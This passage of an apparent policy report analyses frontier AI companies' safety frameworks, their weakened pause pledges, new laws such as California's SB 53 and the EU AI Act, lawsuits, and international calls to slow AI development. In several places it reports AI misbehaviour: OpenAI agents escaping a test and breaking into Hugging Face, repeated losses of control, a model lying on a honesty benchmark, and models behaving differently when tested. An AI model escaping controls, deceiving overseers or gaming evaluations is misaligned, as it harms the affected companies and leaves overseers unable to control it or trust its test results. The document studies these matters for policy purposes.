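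Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Four companies had dropped since the previous edition, in December 2025, and only Meta had risen, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans to prevent advanced AI from escaping human control.

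The finding about pauses matters more for the forecast than the grades do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors do. The reviewers thought the changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A pause would probably set a company back more than any other commitment in a framework, so the race models would lead one to expect companies to retreat from it.

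Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the panel's members share its concerns. More sceptical experts might well have given higher grades, especially for existential safety. The finding about pauses is less open to this objection, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts.

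Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It said its customers can inspect and adapt its models and add the controls they need, and that it sees a danger in a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The argument about customer controls is reasonable for ordinary business use, but those controls do not restrain an attacker who downloads the same model. Mistral could also publish a full safety framework, as the institute recommends, without closing its models. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek were the four companies that did not answer the survey, so they may have lost marks for work the panel could not see.

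Companies under stricter regulation didn't consistently get higher grades. Mistral came last although it is based in the European Union, which the Future of Life Institute calls a leader in AI safety regulation. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to their own initiative. The nine companies differ in many other ways, including money and staff, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any country's rules.

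### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic has retreated from its promise to pause, and it explained the change at length. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an early safety framework. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the protections needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic had promised to put those protections in place whether or not other developers did the same.

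Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is largest for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and publish its findings, but it does not guarantee how safe the result will be.

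Some promises to delay survive, but they now depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no rival is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
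| A rival adopts a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers the case where a rival is close behind and careless, which is when a race is most dangerous. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). That freedom gives outsiders much less assurance than a promise to pause would.

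In return, Anthropic promised to start publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. By April the company had met two of its goals, including the launch of the security projects.

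Anthropic's stated reasons for giving up the promise include competition and the lack of regulation. In the policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and continuing.

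In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) blames an "anti-regulatory political climate" and also gives two reasons that have more to do with science and engineering. The first is that capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. The company's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily show that they are safe, but passing does not show that they are dangerous either. A long laboratory study did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. The second reason is that some protections may be beyond a single company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

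In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is basically giving up hard barriers to releasing a model and will instead rely on arguments that it finds reasonable. He credits the policy with producing somewhat stronger safeguards and encouraging other companies to write frameworks, but adds that requirements changed "when inconvenient".

The policy's history gives that complaint some support. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the range of corrupt insiders that its security standard required those protections to withstand. The company had plausible reasons, since frequent deadlines had rushed the testing and it thought the excluded insiders added little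 to the relevant risks. Still, both times it loosened a rule around the time it had to meet it, and no outside body had to agree.

Supporters reply that people should not have read the policy as an unbreakable promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, Holden Karnofsky writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily have got the impression of a firmer commitment. If he is right that the promise was conditional from the start, the revision was more honest, but the
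original commitment was also less valuable.

According to Zhu's coding, Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 of the 69 commitments in the previous version, strengthened four and added 26 new ones. It published marked-up copies of five other revisions but not of this one. Zhu reports that Anthropic did not mention in its long explanation that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

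### Whether weaker promises mean weaker safety

A company may weaken a promise because it has learned something. When Anthropic dropped a fixed safety margin from its testing rules in 2024, it said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. Keeping a bad test for consistency would not make anyone safer. The evaluation changes in the frameworks may include many such cases, but Zhu's codes can't distinguish them from retreats because they record how a commitment changed but not why.

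A company's stated reason for dropping a safety measure helps show whether a law binding its rivals would bring the measure back. Such a law should make the company willing to restore a measure it dropped because rivals wouldn't follow, but would give it no reason to restore one it dropped because the measure didn't work. Anthropic's promise to pause looks more like a measure dropped because rivals wouldn't follow, since the company still promises to delay when every relevant rival has strong protections. This is the most direct support in the record of voluntary commitments for the idea that a common rule could shorten the safety lag.

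That support is limited because it comes from a company's account of its own decision. Any company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise would have an incentive to blame competitors or governments. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply, so the promise might not take effect even if rivals are careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, companies must be able to see each other's restraint before they can rely on it.

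Voluntary promises can also improve safety before they weaken. Anthropic reports that it developed better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, because it had to meet its own ASL-3 standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies introduced comparable filters against biological weapons. Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway, but a public deadline probably helped. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy still commits it to maintain or improve these protections whatever its rivals do. The retreat therefore mainly affects protections for more dangerous models, many of which do not exist yet.

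Safety practices can also get worse while the written framework stays the same. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations gradually accept warning signs because nothing terrible has happened. Engineers had recorded damage to the space shuttle Challenger's rocket seals for years before it broke apart in 1986, and each safe flight made the next one easier to approve. An AI company could similarly complete every test in its framework and treat each release without a disaster as proof that the tests are good enough. The paper studies organisations that failed, so it can't show how often this drift ends badly, but it gives a good reason not to equate a high framework score with safety.

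Events at OpenAI may illustrate the gap between what companies write in their safety documents and what they decide. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day the companies signed the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had the highest score for keeping the 2023 commitments and one of the better grades in the July index, but neither measure would necessarily have shown how its executives respond to a warning.

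By the time companies made their 2026 revisions, California and the European Union had also begun to require some of them to publish frameworks, so the record is not purely voluntary. Anthropic still dropped its promise to pause. It complained that there was no standard of protection that every frontier developer had to meet, and the new requirements did not provide one.

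## What changed when AI safety rules became law

Frontier developers became subject to their first binding safety rules around the time they were rewriting their voluntary ones. The European Union's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

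These laws mainly require companies to plan how they will manage severe risks and then follow those plans. None of them sets a minimum level of protection that every developer must meet, a standard Anthropic said was missing when it dropped its promise to pause.

### Coverage, duties and penalties

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties cover | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California | Models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and others the EU's AI Office designates |
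| Main demand | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new model | Similar to California | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents and keep models secure |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Enforcer | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
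| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's penalty is by far the heaviest. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. However, the Commission had to wait longer to use its powers, because the Act did not let it fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

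The Act describes companies' duties in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details, including the reporting deadlines in the table. The Code also calls for outside evaluation of models, but a company can skip this if it can't find suitable experts or if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough.

The EU rules also cover more models than California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Epoch AI's estimates of training computation. In May 2026, Epoch AI tracked three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more above only the EU's. By that count, the main duties in California's law, SB 53, would apply only to xAI and OpenAI. Brookings puts the number at five to eight companies, and Anthropic has published a compliance document as if it were covered.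 Developers seldom disclose how much computation they used, so outsiders can't say exactly which companies the law covers.

The American laws focus on catastrophes, which they define as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. EU rules also cover risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

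California defines a reportable incident even more narrowly. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company, Hugging Face. An event like that would count as a loss of control only if somebody was hurt. It could still be reportable if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU's Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

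SB 53 covers models that a company has not released. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for models they use internally, normally every three months. The California Legislature exempted these summaries and the incident reports from public records law. Officials may therefore learn about a dangerous capability early, but outside researchers won't be able to use the reports to measure the safety lag.

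China requires government checks before some AI services are released. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. The measures exempt models that a company uses but doesn't offer to the public in China. The checks mostly cover the content a service produces, so they reveal little about how a Chinese developer handles risks such as loss of control.

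### Why the laws resemble existing practice

American legislators tried stricter rules before SB 53 and RAISE. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put duties on the operators of computing clusters as well as on developers. SB 53 and RAISE were milder from the start, and both lost provisions before they became law.

| Provision | What happened to it |
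|---|---|
| Full shutdown of a dangerous model | It fell with SB 1047, and no newer bill in the comparison revived it |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses too much risk | New York removed it from RAISE |
| Independent evaluation or audit | California and New York removed it, but Illinois kept it in SB 315 |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | California cut it to $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | California kept it for employees, but New York removed it |

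CSIS concludes that the strictest approaches failed and that those which became law mirror what the industry already does. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The laws resemble industry practice partly because the same few companies, along with many of the same researchers and campaign groups, advised legislators in several places at once. CSIS therefore describes the rules as evolving together rather than as copies of a European model.

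Illinois is an important exception. Its SB 315, which the state had recently approved when CSIS made its comparison, requires developers to use outside evaluators, who must report any failure to comply and can face penalties themselves. Legislators can therefore sometimes go beyond common practice, although California and New York both tried to require outside checks and backed down.

A law that requires safety practices a company already follows will do little to shorten that company's safety lag. It could still keep the lag from growing if the company would otherwise drop those practices under pressure from competitors. Anthropic made this argument in December 2025, when it wrote that SB 53 ensured companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

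That claim is accurate but incomplete, because SB 53 lets companies abandon commitments openly. A large developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This duty does more to inform the public about a company's commitments than to protect those commitments. It would still be a real improvement on the voluntary record, in which Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revisions missed most of the material changes.

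### The new compliance documents

Many leading companies had already written a safety framework before SB 53 became law. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, none of which published one only because it had to. Williams and Freund point out that such policies served as a foundation for the regulation. Even xAI, which missed its own deadline by six months, published a full version in August 2025, before Newsom signed the law.

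Companies added a second document once the law required it. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major developer to publish such a framework. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy that can go beyond the law or differ from it.

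OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it needs under the EU's Code. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

A company with both a compliance framework and a voluntary policy can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, which the law does not enforce. Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, argues that Anthropic did this. By her account, its compliance framework sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding protections to them, while its detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy. Two months later, Anthropic removed the voluntary policy's promise to pause. Anthropic's changelog for the policy lists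 five versions between February and July 2026.

The Midas Project campaigns for tougher rules, so its verdict on the document's quality deserves some caution. Still, the text of OpenAI's framework supports the general point. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable. It also says it "may" seek advice from outside experts and that it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable".

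The separation also has a reasonable explanation. A company that faces a penalty for missing any promise in its framework will promise only what it is sure it can deliver. If all its plans were legally binding, it might stop publishing experimental ones, and the public would learn less. Legislators could avoid part of this problem by requiring the binding document to contain a few specific protections.

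A legal duty probably led OpenAI to set out how it assesses loss of control, since SB 53 and the EU's Code both cover that risk. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's voluntary framework has no such assessment, but its compliance framework has three tiers for it. At the lowest tier, a model can complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. At the highest, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and nobody can reliably detect whether it is evading control. OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory.

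### The disputes over OpenAI's models

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not done so.

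OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. The company says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both examined the text and concluded that it was clear. OpenAI's reading would make the promise very hard to enforce, because nobody could show that a model had an ability that the company can't measure. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale.

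The second dispute concerned the new compliance framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a risk tier for either in any of the framework's four categories. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations in the year. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and it had published assessments of both models under its voluntary framework.

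SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise, for each new model, the assessments it made under its legal framework and their results. The lack of tiers therefore looks serious, particularly for loss of control, for which the voluntary framework has no assessment. OpenAI could answer that it promised to use tiers only where practicable. If a court accepted that argument, companies could protect themselves by writing exceptions into their own rules.

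In both disputes, the Midas Project could make its case only because the company had published the rule and a report on the model. But publicity did not settle either disagreement, and the Midas Project can't itself sue for the penalty.

### What California used to sue

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, the state's strongest action against the company. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law can also cover a business practice that breaks another statute, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case.

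Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public and broke its own internal policies. In the complaint, he also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

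The older laws suit this case because they apply to the conduct itself. A state relying only on SB 53 would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, missed a required report or made a misleading statement. Under nuisance law, the state can argue that the testing was dangerous regardless of what OpenAI had written, and ask a court to order changes.

The suit also shows how slowly enforcement moves compared with AI. In the weeks after the July break-in, the state opened a formal investigation, and it served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It sued about four months after the break-in, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by then. Four months is quick for filing a complex lawsuit, but models' time horizons more than double in that time at the latest pace METR reported.

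Private groups have used the same route. Four days before the state sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders to change the companies' conduct. If the groups succeed, judges could set safety requirements that legislators chose to leave out. That would be stricter than SB 53, but companies would find it harder to predict what they had to do to comply.

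### Why the effect of the laws is hard to isolate

A simple before-and-after comparison of public disputes shows no obvious improvement in companies' safety once a law took effect. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that benchmark, and said the rule did not apply to coding models. In February 2026, with SB 53 in force, Google released an update to its Deep Think system that raised its score on a reasoning benchmark from 31.1 to 84.6 percent. Google had promised in its safety framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google first pointed to those of the earlier model and later said it had run additional ones.

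These examples prove little because the Midas Project chose which releases to investigate, and it may investigate more thoroughly now that a broken promise can also break the law. A fair comparison would include every major release in both periods and have people who did not know the dates judge whether each company had followed its own rules. It would also compare safety test results, since a company could fully follow rules that require little.

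Even a careful study would have trouble separating the effects of SB 53 from those of other events in 2026. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April because of the model's cyber abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and six companies signed the White House Accord in September. If companies tightened their security in the autumn, SB 53 would be one of several plausible causes, and probably a weaker one than the break-in.

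Comparing companies covered by a law with those that aren't partly separates the law's effect from the effect of incidents, because every company saw the same incidents. But few companies are covered, so a single lapse at one company could change the result. The uncovered companies are also smaller and less capable, so they face different risks.

Comparing countries is not a much better way to measure a law's effect. The leading companies sell largely the same models in California, New York and Europe, and a safeguard built for one market often protects users in the others. OpenAI wrote one document for both SB 53 and the EU's Code. If that document improved the company's practices, it would be hard to tell which of the two caused the improvement. Equal safety in Europe and America might even mean that the European rules worked so well that their benefits spread to America.

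Comparing the different duties in SB 53 would be more informative than comparing companies or countries. Companies had already published safety frameworks before the law, so changes there are weak evidence of its effect. Reporting incidents to a government and summarising the risks of unreleased models for officials were less routine, so if SB 53 changed behaviour, the change should be larger in those areas.

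California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymous totals of critical safety incidents from January 2027. These will be a weak test of whether the law has raised the standard, partly because California's narrow definition may leave very few incidents to count. RAISE, which starts the same month, is also a weak test because it places similar duties on the same companies as SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 is a stronger test. If companies begin hiring outside evaluators only when it requires them to, and use them even for models they had planned to assess themselves, that would be good evidence that a law had raised the standard.

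### Whether disclosure is enough

Dario Amodei used to think that disclosure was the right level of regulation, but in June 2026 he argued for more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers, while disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws. He now thinks that models such as Mythos have supplied that evidence, and he wants governments to regulate frontier models more like aircraft.

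Under Anthropic's proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to meet strong security standards and report incidents promptly.

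The power to block a release matters more than pre-release testing. In 2026 the US government already had agreements with five companies to evaluate their models before release, but the companies took part by choice. CSIS similarly points out that Anthropic held back its Mythos model voluntarily, that no authority could have forced it to, and that another company might have decided differently. A binding rule would also remove the competitive disadvantage of being cautious.

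The main objection is that a legal test can be no more reliable than the science behind it. Gallagher cites Dean Ball, a policy analyst who sees SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as a strength because the technology changes too fast for officials to write the standards. Anthropic has had difficulty establishing whether its own models are dangerous in biology, which gives that view some support. A regulator with the same evidence would risk either blocking a harmless model or approving a dangerous one.

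Cybersecurity is the best place to start mandatory testing, because testers can see whether a model can break into a realistic network. A pass would be much weaker evidence for loss of control, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Mandatory testing could then make an unsafe model look officially approved. This is a reason to let testers report that they don't know whether a model is safe, and to decide in advance what a company must do in that case.

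A government that can block products can also abuse that power. Amodei accepts this and would limit the power to the four dangers, with protections against political favouritism. CSIS is concerned that if evaluators face penalties for their own mistakes under the Illinois law, some independent researchers may stop doing the work, and there are few of them already.

Supporters of a light federal standard worry more about conflicting state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without adding a federal requirement to publish safety frameworks. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act, which would create a framework requirement like those in state law and override state laws on AI development for three years. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed turning SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's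 SB 315 into federal law that same month.

One national rule would save companies some work and would cover developers in states that have no law of their own. But the burden of conflicting state laws is easy to overstate, because CSIS finds that the state bills have grown steadily more alike. A weak national rule is the larger concern, because states could not strengthen their own rules in response to new dangers during a three-year override. In that period, models' time horizons would grow about a thousandfold at the latest pace METR reports, or nearly fiftyfold at the slower average since 2019.

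Anthropic would let Congress override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as its own proposal, and only for the specific tasks that the federal government took over. This would give companies less certainty, since states could still regulate everything else. But if the federal standard turned out to be too weak, states would remain free to try a better one.

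## What international coordination on AI has and has not done

Governments have coordinated on AI since 2023, mostly by sharing research, tests and promises. They have not agreed on any binding limit on how capable an AI system may be or how fast a company may develop one.

| Kind of coordination | Main example | Safety measure it can be shown to have produced |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | *International AI Safety Report* | None directly |
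| Shared testing | Network of government AI institutes | Joint tests, but no known safeguard that depended on the network |
| Shared pledges | Companies' promises at the Seoul summit | Safety frameworks at several companies that had none |
| Mutual limits | None in force for frontier AI | None |

### What shared science, testing and pledges produced

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The report gives them a common account of the evidence, which should make later agreements easier to negotiate. But nobody has to act on it, so any effect on safety measures is indirect and hard to trace. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition even though backing it commits a government to almost nothing, which is a bad sign for agreements that would burden American companies.

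Shared testing began with national institutes. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how Britain and the United States set up the first ones and how the United States announced an international network of them in autumn 2024. Both countries then changed course. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the new task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

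Several institutes still test models together, but the work with the clearest value for safety, such as attempts to break companies' safeguards, comes from AISI, a national body that could have done it without a network. The network may contribute by spreading AISI's methods to countries with less expertise, though this would matter more if those countries had frontier developers.

The summits produced the pledges, and their changing titles suggest a shift away from safety. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, the 2025 Paris meeting the AI Action Summit, and the February 2026 New Delhi meeting the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, moved in the same direction. Its 2023 code of conduct covered safety research and testing for biological threats, but Kraus found that its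 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety".

The promise companies made in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety frameworks is the international agreement most likely to have had a real effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written theirs, so the promise probably mattered most for companies that followed, such as xAI. The G7 code is less likely to have had much effect. According to a former White House adviser whom Kraus quotes, its drafters "built heavily upon" what companies had already promised the American government, so little of what companies did afterwards can be credited to the code.

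### Whether any binding limit is in force

No binding international agreement limits the training of frontier models. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit AI capabilities. Kraus notes that the United States had sought exemptions for private companies, which do nearly all frontier development.

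The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have agreed on much narrower things. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on limiting AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons, which restricts one use of AI but not its development. In September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could speed up the response to an incident that crosses borders, so it may become the first safety measure to come out of cooperation between the two governments. It would not delay the capability that caused the incident.

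### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counts 1,224 signatures. An early tally found 546 signers at Anthropic (about 10 percent of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 at Google (about 2 percent). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

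The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them and said they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, but not a pause itself. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone. The statement is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure described in the race models. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a limit, because signers give up very little by asking a government to build tools. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger.

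Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two would be far more useful now because current models show many of the failures researchers need to study.

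Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Under the second, competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, and Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need government support.

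Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly backed the essay. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and said it did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted by Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, read the essay as a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. A common limit could well protect the leading companies, but this has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

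ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed President Donald Trump's opposition among the obstacles to an AI slowdown, along with competition and the pursuit of profit, and reported that the White House did not want to lose its edge over China. His administration had already resisted international rules at the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance said that restricting AI would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Trump signed the White House Accord two weeks after Amodei's essay, but it does not limit the pace of AI development.

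Britain has since made the most ambitious official proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
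- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third aims resemble the disclosure and testing rules in some existing laws and bills. None of the four aims limits speed or computing power. The first may also be more than anyone can achieve. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. AISI plans to publish details of new international standards, which should show whether the Compact would require companies to do anything they do not already do.

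### Whether any developer slowed down

Anthropic did slow down modestly. On 30 November it said it had postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

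Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on improving future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had gone public that same month.

At the latest pace METR has measured, models' time horizons grow by about 30 percent in six weeks and 9 percent in 14 days. A single delay of either length won't close a lag of many months. It matters more for competition, since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The waiting period could matter more over time because it applies to every new frontier model, whereas Anthropic has postponed pretraining only once.

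There is less evidence that the other companies slowed down. In August, a month before Amodei's essay, OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. It also postponed its plans to go public while it worked on safety, but it had released GPT-6 Astra by mid-November. One day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind, some of whose leaders signed the July statement, credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Google DeepMind may have slowed down in ways it did not disclose, but nothing public suggests that it did.

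These events fit the race models fairly well. Many people backed a common limit, few gave anything up, and the company that gave up most chose a waiting period far shorter than its chief executive thinks the industry needs. But the events also count against the strongest version of the argument, that no company ever holds back alone. Anthropic says it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It gives no breakdown by severity, but this is at least a safety measure that a delay helped to produce, and no international agreement played a part.

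### How strong the temptation to cheat is

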